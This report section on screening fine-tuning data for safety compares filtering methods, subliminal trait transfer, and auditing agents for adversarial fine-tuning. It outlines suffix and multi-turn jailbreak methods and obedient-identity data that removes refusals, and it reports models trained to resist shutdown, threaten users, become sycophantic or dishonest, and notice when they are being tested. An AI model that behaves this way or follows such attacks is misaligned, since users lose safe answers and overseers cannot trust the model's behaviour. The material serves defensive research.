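*Follow the Gradient* compares training on all of Tulu 3 with training on four versions that each leave out 20% of the examples. One version leaves out examples chosen at random. The other three leave out examples chosen by a language-model judge, by He and colleagues' method, or by the paper's own gradient filter, which produced SafeTulu. The researchers trained each model three times on each version.

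They then attacked the models in two ways. The suffix attack, GCG, adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string over 500 steps to make the model more likely to comply. The multi-turn attack, ActorBreaker, begins with innocent questions about people, organisations or documents connected with a harmful subject and moves toward the harmful request over several messages. It succeeds if any answer in the conversation is harmful. The table gives the success rate of the suffix attack first, then that of the multi-turn attack.

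| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% / 43.0% | 38.0% / 42.7% | 48.3% / 47.0% | 11.7% / 41.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% / 41.7% | 40.0% / 43.3% | 48.0% / 46.0% | 9.7% / 43.7% |
| Language-model judge | 47.3% / 39.7% | 39.0% / 41.7% | 46.3% / 45.7% | 8.7% / 43.3% |
| He and colleagues' method | 46.3% / 42.0% | 35.3% / 43.3% | 49.0% / 46.7% | 9.3% / 41.3% |
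| SafeTulu | 37.0% / 36.3% | 30.3% / 39.7% | 41.3% / 43.3% | 7.0% / 37.7% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every column. The headline reduction in attack success of up to 22% is relative. For Qwen3, the suffix attack's success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, a 22% relative reduction. The relative reductions for the small Llama and Olmo models were 20% and 14%.

For the small models, training on less data can't explain the improvement, because random removal left the suffix attack about as successful as before or slightly more so. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the attack's success rate fell by 4.7 points with SafeTulu but also by 2.0 points with random removal. SafeTulu beat the judge by 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance with three training runs each.

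The multi-turn attack was harder to stop. SafeTulu lowered its success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with the full dataset, but the attack still succeeded at least 36% of the time against every model. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the suffix attack well even without filtering, but it was about as vulnerable to the multi-turn attack as the small models. A developer who tested it with only the suffix attack would have judged it much safer than it was. Stronger attackers would probably succeed more often, since the model that planned these conversations had only 14 billion parameters.

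The study shows that SafeTulu is a safer dataset than Tulu 3. It doesn't report attack success rates from before the fine-tuning, so it can't show what share of the damage the filter prevented.

Filtering had little effect on the models' abilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on SafeTulu instead of the full dataset changed scores by between −1.0 point (school mathematics) and +2.3 points (general knowledge). The model refused slightly fewer harmless requests (66.5% compared with 68.6%), so it did not become safer by refusing more of everything. Both refusal rates are very high, but the test consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

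The small models provide weaker evidence about ability. They scored between 19% and 28% on medical questions, roughly what guessing would achieve, so the test could hardly detect a loss. The filter probably contributed little to the rise in Qwen3's instruction-following score with SafeTulu, from 37.2% to 46.1%. Removing data at random raised the score to 45.2%, and results on the full dataset varied widely between runs.

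### Specialised data

Most companies fine-tune on much narrower data than Alpaca or Tulu 3. Li and colleagues, who developed LARF, tested it on programming, medical and mathematics datasets. They took 10,000 examples from each and removed 2,000, either at random or with LARF. GPT-4o then rated the trained models' answers to DirectHarm4. The table gives the share of answers that received the most harmful rating, first after random removal and then after removal with LARF.

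| Dataset | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder (programming) | 28.00% → 22.00% | 14.50% → 10.25% | 37.50% → 31.50% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.50% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 18.75% → 18.00% | 14.50% → 14.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

On average, LARF lowered the rate by 2.7 points more than random removal did. In five of the nine cases, the difference was less than one point, or at most three answers out of 400. The benefit was clearest for programming data, where all three models improved by more than four points. LARF reduced performance on the intended tasks by at most half a point.

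These improvements are much smaller than the 27-point reduction Zhang and colleagues measured for LARF with Qwen2.5 on Alpaca. Some of the difference arises because a random selection is a tougher baseline than the full dataset. Li and colleagues also trained fewer of the model's parameters and counted only the worst answers as successes. The data may matter too, since thousands of similar mathematics solutions give a filter less to choose between than a mixture of recipes, poems and advice. If so, Larkfield's support conversations would benefit less than Alpaca did.

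The same researchers also tested LARF on larger models with the medical data. It reduced the rate from 56.50% to 55.75% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a difference of three answers, and from 36.50% to 36.00% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a difference of two. The rate for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell further, from 26.25% to 20.25%.

### Datasets with harmful examples mixed in

Filtering helps far more when a few very harmful examples cause most of the damage. Hu and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to 1,000 chat summaries and trained Llama 3.1 on the mixture. They used three kinds of harmful example: direct answers to dangerous questions, toxic conversations Anthropic had collected, and conversations that give the assistant an obedient identity. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

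| Filter | Direct harmful answers | Toxic conversations | Obedient identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| No filter | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

The missing control matters less here because removing a tenth of the data at random would leave about 90 harmful examples, and ten were enough to break the refusals of the models Qi and colleagues tested.

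Llama Guard did nearly as well as GradShield when the harm was plain in the text, so a content filter may be enough for such data. GradShield's gradient-based method had a much clearer advantage on the obedient-identity conversations. Llama Guard's results on these also varied greatly across the five training runs (a standard deviation of 25 points), while GradShield's barely varied. GradShield worked about as well on two other Llama models and on Qwen2.5, where it cut rates from 96% or more to 1% or less.

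The filtered models still learned their tasks. The quality score for chat summaries was 0.53 with or without GradShield, up from 0.34 before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also tested other tasks in place of the summaries. Accuracy with GradShield was one point lower than without it on classifying news, four points higher on school mathematics, and two to three points lower on two sets of science questions. Each task had 100 test questions, so these differences are a few answers each.

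GradShield's initial cut-off became less reliable as the share of harmful examples rose. After one round of filtering, the attack success rate was 2% when 30% of the data was harmful, 26% when 50% was harmful, and 95% when 90% was harmful. A second round lowered the last two rates to 1% and 25%. A company that receives a file with 90% harmful examples has good reason to reject it rather than try to clean it.

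### Why the ranking of methods is uncertain

Each of these studies finds that its own method works best. The researchers may well be right, but they set up the competing methods themselves, often with reference sets different from the original ones. SEAL's results varied widely between tests. It prevented 38% of the damage to Llama 3.1 in the Alpaca test by Zhang and colleagues, but made no difference in the mixture of chat summaries and harmful answers. Li and colleagues found it worse than random removal for Llama 3.1 on medical data, with a rate of 18.00% compared with 11.00%.

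Some of the published results for SEAL also look wrong. Li and colleagues trained one set of models on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples and another on the 1,000 lowest-ranked. SEAL's attack success rates are identical for the two groups in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and test. Even a useless ranking would produce some differences by chance. Zhang and colleagues report nearly all the same figures for their own version of this experiment, so neither set of results is good evidence about SEAL.

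Small differences in training can also affect measured safety more than the choice of method. Both teams trained Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Dolly examples, without filtering, and tested it on DirectHarm4 with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 21.50%, and Li and colleagues measured 54.00%. Both averaged over three random selections and used similar training settings, though one team averaged each update over twice as many examples.

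Results from different papers therefore can't be combined into one ranking. A fair comparison would need an independent team to run every method with the same data, reference set and training settings, repeat each run several times, and include random removal as a baseline. It should also test larger models, since nearly all those tested here have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### How much to remove

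Removing more data doesn't always make a model safer. *Follow the Gradient* tested five removal fractions with Llama 3.2 1B and measured how often the suffix attack succeeded.

| Share of data removed | Language-model judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge helped slightly until it had removed 10% of the data, and the gradient filter helped until it had removed 20%. Removing more made the model less safe in both cases. The researchers suggest that the judge runs out of damaging examples sooner and starts to remove ones that support safety. This fits the finding that randomly removing 20% of the data left a rate of 40.0%, about the same as the judge's at that level. The gradient filter may have had a similar problem at 40%, since at 20% it had already removed about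 two-fifths of the examples in the two main safety collections.

When 5% or 10% of the data was removed, the gradient filter's lead over the judge was only 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. On this evidence, a team that plans to remove a small share of its data has little reason to prefer the gradient filter. The best fraction to remove could be quite different for another dataset or model, because the researchers tested the fractions on only one dataset and one model.

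Fine-tuning on very strictly filtered data can make a model safer than it was before. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples, its attack success rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 9.25% to 0.25%. But the responses in those examples averaged only 26 tokens, so the model may have given less harmful detail just because it had learned to answer everything in a sentence or two.

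Average capability scores can also hide the loss of useful examples. The filter that produced SafeTulu removed 32% of No Robots, a collection of human-written demonstrations, but only 9% of the synthetic PersonaHub examples. None of the capability tests measures how natural the assistant's replies sound. Larkfield could check for a similar effect by comparing the conversations it removes with the ones it keeps, by topic and length, and by testing the trained assistant on every kind of customer question.

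Developers can test several fractions on their own data, but each requires a separate training run. They then need to test the final model on a fresh set of requests, because choosing the fraction that scores best on one set makes the result look slightly better than it is.

### Computing and reading time

The methods differ more in computing time than in results. SEAL took 80 GPU-hours in the timings by Zhang and colleagues (two GPUs for 40 hours) and 48 in those by Li and colleagues (eight GPUs for six hours). The activation methods took half an hour or less and needed 16 to 18 gigabytes of memory, so they could run on a good desktop graphics card. GradSafe needed about 48 gigabytes.

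Scoring examples with gradients is fast if the scoring model is small. At the speed reported in *Follow the Gradient*, one H100 processor could score 10,000 examples of average length in about five minutes. The scores came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, yet the filtered data made Llama and Olmo models safer, including one more than ten times as large. This is encouraging for customers of closed models, who have to rely on scores from another model, although none of these studies tested the filtered data on a closed model.

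Repeated training can take far more compute than scoring. Hu and colleagues estimate that computing GradShield's scores adds 25% to the compute for a typical job of four passes through the data. The second training run would bring the total for a contaminated dataset to the equivalent of about nine passes instead of four, even if the first cut-off works.

For a small company, people's time may be the largest expense. If Larkfield automatically removes 20% of its 10,000 conversations, it loses 2,000 examples that staff and customers took time to produce. Reading them before removal, at a minute each, would take 33 hours. Larkfield could review only the 300 highest-scoring conversations in five hours, but none of the studies tested a filter with human review.

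### Adding safety examples

Instead of removing damaging examples, a developer can add examples of the assistant refusing harmful requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that models became much safer when about 3% of their training data was safety examples, but that adding too many made them refuse harmless requests. For Larkfield, 3% would be about 300 examples.

Hu and colleagues compared this approach with filtering by adding 100 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples to each of their mixtures.

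| Method | Direct harmful answers | Toxic conversations | Obedient identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Add 100 safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| Remove examples with GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Adding 100 refusals hardly helped against the 100 direct harmful answers. The model was learning to refuse some dangerous questions and answer others, and the answers evidently had more influence. A developer who knows or suspects that a dataset contains such answers should remove them before doing anything else.

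Adding examples did slightly better than filtering on the toxic conversations. It also prevented most of the damage from the obedient-identity conversations, and the summaries were about as good as with no defence. Customers of closed models can use this method too, because it needs no gradients or activations. But Hu and colleagues did not test whether the extra examples made the model refuse harmless requests, the main risk that Bianchi and colleagues found.

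Safety examples may be most useful when many ordinary examples each weaken safety slightly. A filter then has no small group of examples that cause most of the damage to remove, and nothing in the dataset contradicts the added refusals. The results from Alpaca and Dolly suggest that this situation is common, since removing the worst 20% of examples still left Llama 3.1 far less safe than the original model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety, and recommend combining it with training methods that protect refusals. The restriction on opening tokens that Qi and colleagues tested is one such method.

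Filtering and adding safety examples could also work together, but Hu and colleagues tested them only as alternatives. Larkfield should filter before adding safety examples, because a filter that wrongly flags refusals as harmful might delete the new examples. To measure the benefit of combining the two steps, it could train one model with neither step, one with only filtering, one with only the added examples and one with both. It could then test all four on harmful requests and on harmless questions about knives, cleaning products and hot oil.

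## Which harmful effects can a check before training miss?

A filter can only remove examples that score high on whatever it measures. Some datasets change a model in ways that no single example shows, and others change a behaviour that the people screening them didn't think to measure.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of the teacher model that generated its training data, even though the data is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect using teachers that favoured a particular animal but generated only number sequences, code or reasoning steps.

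Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, tested whether sycophancy can pass this way. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

1. They trained one copy to agree with users' false statements. This teacher gave sycophantic answers more than 90% of the time.
2. They trained another copy to correct users. This was the student.
3. They asked the teacher for 10,000 sequences of 20 random numbers and discarded any that contained a number with strong associations, such as 666 or 911.
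4. They trained copies of the student on between 100 and 8,000 of these sequences and tested each copy for sycophancy.

As a control, they trained other copies of the student on sequences from the original GPT-2.

About 250 of the teacher's sequences raised the student's sycophancy rate to about 94%. Adding more changed the rate by only about 10 percentage points in either direction. Vir and Bhatnagar describe this as a sharp threshold, but they tested no amounts between 100 and 250, so the rise may have been more gradual.

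The experiment is weak evidence about modern assistants. A small sentence-similarity model scored the answers, and it may have counted similar wording as sycophancy. GPT-2 also follows instructions poorly, and the only filter the researchers describe looked for particular numbers. Some of the teacher's "sequences" may therefore have contained ordinary sycophantic text, and the control would not rule this out. Scores on public reasoning tests fell by about 25% in the control models too, so the teacher's sycophancy can't explain that loss.

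There is stronger evidence for subliminal learning in larger models, though not for sycophancy. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) told teacher models to love a particular animal, actor or politician. They then trained each student model on 10,000 number sequences from one teacher. After training on sequences from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. Before this training, Qwen declined to name a favourite politician 20% to 25% of the time. It declined less often after training on sequences from the politician-loving teachers.

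A simple classifier trained to distinguish a teacher's sequences from the control's had an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance. A content filter would have even less to detect, since it screens for harmful meaning.

The effect varied widely. Ministral-8B showed almost none, and Qwen became less likely to name three of the animals its teachers favored. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and one-digit numbers transmitted them more strongly than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. A screener therefore can't yet predict which teachers and tasks are risky.

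In both studies, the student and teacher started from the same base model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, note that transfer may require the teacher and student to share an architecture. If so, choosing a teacher from another model family would reduce this risk, but the student could still learn sycophancy from openly sycophantic replies.

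Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from the model that wrote them to a model trained on them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 nano and checked by two automated judges and a keyword filter. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student model, two passed weakly and one didn't pass. If Larkfield asked a model to tidy the wording of its support conversations, even accurate paraphrases might carry some of that model's traits. The study did not test safety-related traits, and no person checked how faithful the paraphrases were.

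A student may also acquire traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). Testing the student only for the teacher's known trait could miss the related ones.

### Acceptable examples with a harmful combined effect

Some effects depend on what a set of examples has in common. In a mid-2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler, such as a favourite soup and composer. After training, the model began to identify as him. A reviewer who judged each fact separately would have had no reason to remove any. Reviewers can miss obedience bias in the same way when it is a pattern across replies that each look reasonable.

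In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking datasets that cause behaviour unrelated to their content. Each dataset had about 150 prompts and responses. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on the candidates and kept 6,575 that increased one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and threatening the user. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

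They then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Many datasets increased more than one behaviour, so the table gives two ways of scoring the answers.

| Who predicted | Chose any behaviour the dataset increased | Chose the behaviour the search had targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
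| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The first column makes prediction look easier than it was, because about 67% of the datasets in this test increased resistance to shutdown. Always predicting an increase would have been more accurate than the researchers' predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better than that baseline, which suggests that a language-model judge could help to audit whole datasets. But it was given a list of the eight possible behaviours, which a team screening its own data would not have.

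Most of the effects also appeared in other models. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets increased the target behaviour in all five. Of the datasets whose effect automated auditors had failed to predict, 53% did so.

These results don't show how often ordinary data has such effects, because the researchers deliberately looked for them. Many of the increases were small, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same dataset again. A few examples could also account for much of a dataset's effect. Still, the problem isn't confined to artificial data, as Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty.

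### When the screen measures a different behaviour

A screen for dangerous answers need not detect sycophancy, even when it works as intended. Suppose a screener scores examples along a direction *v*_danger, while sycophancy lies along another direction, *v*_syc, and both have length 1. If a training reply would move the model's activations a distance *d* purely toward sycophancy, its score on the danger screen is

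$$(d\,v_{\text{syc}})\cdot v_{\text{danger}}=d\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the directions. With a cosine of 0.2, a sycophantic push of 0.9 scores only 0.18. Larkfield could build both directions from its own reference sets and calculate the cosine. If it is low, the shop needs a separate screen for sycophancy. A high cosine would be less conclusive, because both directions might reflect some other shared feature, such as a cheerful tone.

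The choice of reference set or scoring model can cause similar misses, as it did in the gradient experiments with hate speech and insecure code. A low score is therefore evidence only about the behaviour in the reference set, as the scoring model represents it.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) tried to predict 16 kinds of misbehaviour separately, including sycophancy and deception. Their benchmark tests predictions of whether training a given model on a given dataset will increase a given behaviour by more than harmless training would. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a prediction, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

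In the researchers' own method, an agent reads the dataset and rates how strongly it pushes toward each kind of misbehaviour. A statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the behaviour increased after other training runs and how prone the model being fine-tuned already is to it. The method scored 0.801. On a test set in which half the answers were yes, it was right 69.7% of the time.

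This is useful progress, but it doesn't give screeners a reliable test for sycophancy. The forecast relied almost entirely on the rating of a dataset's strongest push toward any misbehaviour, rather than the rating of its push toward the misbehaviour being predicted. It may therefore be better at recognising bad datasets than at predicting which misbehaviour they will cause. When Chen and colleagues used the ratings to filter UltraChat, a public conversation dataset, the trained models usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but a separate audit of the models' conversations showed little advantage over using all the data.

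Someone who knows how a filter works can also adapt a dataset to evade it, so a filter that does well on a fixed test set may still fail against such an attacker.

### Auditing the trained model

Some side effects can't be predicted from the data, so a developer also has to test the trained model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines side-effect misalignment as a change that only such testing can reveal.

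Egler and colleagues built an agent that audits a fine-tuning job before the customer can use the fine-tuned model. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, can read individual training examples or request a summary of the whole dataset. It can question the original and fine-tuned models and compare their answers. It can also write code and run Qi and colleagues' benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which it may adapt to patterns it finds in the data. After about 20 steps, it reports its evidence and a risk score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means that safe behaviour remained consistent, and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic failures.

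The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had fine-tuned, eight with known attacks and five for harmless purposes. A content filter had passed the training data for all eight attacks. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of attacked models that ended in a correct warning, at two false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
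|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Reading the dataset was most useful when the agent could then test its suspicions on the trained model. For example, the agent recognised that the obedient-identity data trained the model to ignore safety rules under a particular system prompt. It confirmed this by testing the model with that prompt, which a standard safety test would not have included.

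The best detection rate, 56.2%, is fragile because it depends on allowing one false alarm, which is 1% of the 100 audits run on the five harmless models. Raising the threshold to exclude that false alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. The same change lowers detection by only 2.4 points in the set-up without code or summaries, so a provider might prefer that set-up. Having another agent review ten separate audits also helped. With only the dataset and the ability to question the models, this arrangement caught 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, though it requires at least ten times as many audits.

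Most warnings could still be wrong if malicious jobs are rare. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 and wrongly flag about 99 others. A person should therefore review any flagged job before the provider rejects it.

Some false alarms pointed to real weaknesses. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. In this test, "harmless" refers only to the customer's purpose, so a provider that cares about accidental damage might find some of these warnings useful.

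The audit's detection rate was lowest for subliminal learning, where a model was trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher. Many of the successful detections in that case began with a suspicion about the wording of the prompts. The agent also looks mainly for dangerous behaviour, so a Larkfield assistant that refuses all 330 harmful requests could pass even if it wrongly tells customers to put cast-iron pans in the dishwasher.

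### Testing for sycophancy and other chosen traits

A developer can test for sycophancy directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an audit in which two other models investigated the same 1,300 or so scenarios, playing users and setting up tasks in about 2,600 sessions. A separate model scored Opus 4.8's behaviour on several dozen measures, including sycophancy, which Anthropic defines here as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas.

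Larkfield could run a much smaller test with 100 messages from customers who are wrong about a product or policy. It would send each message to both the original model and the fine-tuned one, with the same store policies in the prompt. If the original wrongly agreed 10 times and the fine-tuned model 25 times, the increase would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25 percentage points. That would be good evidence that fine-tuning had made the assistant more sycophantic, even if its attack success rate had not changed. Customers of closed models can use this test because it doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

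Artificial tests may not show how a model behaves with real users. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could easily tell fully simulated sessions from real internal ones, though it had more trouble with sessions based on real coding work. When researchers altered the model's activations to make it less aware of being tested, its behaviour changed only moderately. Larkfield could reduce the problem by testing the model on real customer messages that it kept out of the training data.

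Tests can also miss a behaviour that appears only with particular wording. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for exposing such behaviour by training 3% to 25% of a model's parameters toward it. Models that already have the hidden behaviour tend to learn it in fewer steps than models without it. The auditor still has to suspect a particular behaviour first. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that how easily an audit finds a hidden behaviour also depends on how the model acquired it.

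Methods that read a model's internal activity might reduce the need to guess. *CANARY* (2026) claims to detect harmful fine-tuning without labelled examples, even when there is too little harmful data for a classifier to detect a change in the model's answers. Its datasets contain only synthetic medical advice, so Larkfield would first have to check that it works on models trained on support conversations.

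## How does screening fit into data governance?

Data governance means assigning responsibility for where data comes from, what an organisation may use it for, how people check it and what they record. Screening is part of the checking. A filter can score 10,000 conversations, but someone has to decide which scores are too high, who reads the flagged examples and whether the rest are good enough to train on. Someone also has to check things that filters don't, such as whether customers agreed to have their messages used for training.

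### One dataset from source to release

Suppose Larkfield Kitchenware makes one employee responsible for its 10,000 support conversations. She starts by listing their sources. Customers wrote to the shop for help with an order, and EU data protection law limits the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. Because training a model is a different purpose, she checks what the shop's privacy notice told customers before anyone works on the text.

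If another model wrote some of the replies, she records its name and version and checks that its licence allows this use. It is best to do this promptly, since the original responses may not be kept for long. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* suggests building datasets from a larger model's responses, and one of the company's services stores those responses for 30 days by default.

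The privacy check comes next, before reviewers and outside services see the conversations. Software replaces names, addresses and card numbers with placeholders. Removing these details also protects customers after training, because a model can sometimes reproduce rare details from its training data. The software may miss details that identify someone without naming them, such as a customer's account of a kitchen fire that made the local news.

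The harm screen then flags 244 conversations. A reviewer removes 30, rewrites 15 and keeps the other 199. The removals leave 9,970 conversations for the obedience audit. In 400 of these, the customer is mistaken, wants something against store policy or leaves out a fact the assistant needs. The assistant goes along with the customer in 120, so the conditional compliance rate is 30%. The shop corrects those 120 replies and puts all 135 rewritten conversations back through the harm screen. It runs the audit after the removals because deleting examples can change the balance between agreement and correction.

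A second employee approves the dataset, since the person who built it has a deadline and may be too willing to pass it. The approval covers one purpose and one base model (the model the shop is about to fine-tune). Conversations that suit a kitchenware assistant may not suit one that gives medical advice.

Larkfield could still train on the wrong file, such as last week's version uploaded by mistake. To catch this, the shop can compare cryptographic hashes of the approved and uploaded files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It changes if anyone alters even one character, so matching hashes mean the files are identical.

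After training, the shop tests the assistant on harmful requests and on messages from customers who are wrong. The shop should set the passing scores before training, because once it has paid for the training it will be tempted to accept a weak result. If the assistant fails, the shop re-examines the data.

Later changes mean repeating some of this work.

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| 500 new conversations | Permission, privacy and harm checks on the new ones, then the obedience audit on the whole dataset |
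| New base model | Gradient and activation scores, which depend on the model |
| New version of the safety classifier | The harm screen |
| New return policy | The review of every reply that applies the policy |
| A customer withdraws permission | The removal of that customer's conversations from every copy |

The shop also needs a new approval whenever the dataset or the base model changes, and it has to test any model it retrains. Customers of closed models can't always choose when the base model changes. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

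### What to record

A useful record lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct what happened to the data. Larkfield's might contain the following.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | "Support 3", 9,970 conversations, with sources and hash |
| Base model | Name and exact release |
| Filter version | The classifier's release, and the full written policy given to any language-model judge |
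| Thresholds | Flag at 0.40 for violence and 0.20 for personal information |
| Changes | 30 conversations removed and 135 rewritten, each with an identifier |
| Reasons | "Tells the customer to tape down a safety switch" |
| Flags overruled | 199 conversations kept, each with a reason |
| Reviewer and approver | Names and dates |
| Test results | Scores before and after training, with the test messages |

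A record of the filter version and threshold explains screening decisions that would otherwise look arbitrary. For example, a conversation that scores 0.30 for violence passes at a threshold of 0.40 but is flagged at 0.25. If it passes one screen and the next one flags it, reviewers can use the record to tell whether the text, the classifier or the threshold changed.

The overruled flags are worth keeping because the same classifier will raise them again, and rereading 199 conversations at a minute each would take more than three hours. The flags also show where the filter is weak. If 150 of them are about kitchen knives, the shop has good reason to adjust its threshold for violence.

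The record also helps when the finished assistant makes a mistake. If the assistant tells a customer to put a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher, the shop can look up the training replies about cast iron and see whether the obedience audit covered them. If one of those replies is wrong, the shop can correct it before training again, though finding it wouldn't prove that it caused the mistake.

A record that contains every removed conversation creates its own privacy risk. Larkfield can keep only identifiers and the reasons for removal in the main record, and store the removed text separately with restricted access and a deletion date. If a customer asks the shop to delete her conversations, the identifiers also make it easier to find them in every version of the dataset.

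### What the commercial services check

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can check the uploaded file, the trained model or both. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Before training, the service screens the file for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the service tells the customer which categories it found. After training, the service simulates conversations with the new model to check for the same kinds of harm, and blocks the model if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check. The page covers older models, so the same checks may not apply to newer ones.

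OpenAI's guide describes in detail how the company tests the trained model but doesn't explain how it checks the training file. Customers learn about that check from the error message when a file fails. The model test covers 13 categories, including threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm, illicit acts and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model if too many answers fail. The customer can see which categories caused the block.

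Neither company lists obedience bias among its categories. An assistant that agrees with every mistaken customer could therefore pass, as long as its answers avoid the listed harms. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well, and obedience bias is a good reason to do so.

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used it. From 2 July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It set 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

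Customers can lose their records in the same way. OpenAI's guide advises them to set up evaluations before fine-tuning, but the company scheduled its evaluation platform to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to shut down on 30 November. Customers who kept their only test results there would need to export them before the shutdown.

In 2024, Stanford HAI listed Amazon and Google among the companies that offered or planned to offer fine-tuning services. Before uploading data to any service, a customer should ask whether the company checks the file, the trained model, or both; which behaviours it tests; and what it will disclose if a job fails.

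### Rejections and appeals

Knowing only the category of a suspected harm often isn't enough to fix a dataset. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file for GPT-4.1 mini although the same file had worked for GPT-3.5. The customer had checked the entries with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none even at a very strict threshold. Another customer, in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, asks whether the fine-tuning check is stricter than the public tool or adds up risk across the whole file. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a similar problem with GPT-4o on Microsoft's service.

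These complaints don't show how often the checks are wrong. Customers whose files pass have little reason to post, and nobody else can inspect the rejected files. A file that passes a moderation tool can also still deserve rejection, like the obedient-identity conversations that Qi and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's error message lists two possible reasons for rejection without telling the customer which applies: too many examples violate its policies, or the file tries to make the model produce prohibited output.

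Without more detail about why a file was rejected, a customer can only experiment. If a single example in a file of 10,000 caused the rejection, repeatedly halving the file and uploading one half would narrow the search in ten uploads to about ten examples, the smallest file OpenAI accepts. But if the service rejects files for their total number of doubtful examples, both halves might pass, and the customer would learn only that the rule depends on the whole file.

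The check may also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained with the same data and settings, but the new model failed OpenAI's safety tests, which the earlier one had passed. A reply in the thread said OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. The customer had apparently done nothing wrong, but would have needed records of the earlier run to show that.

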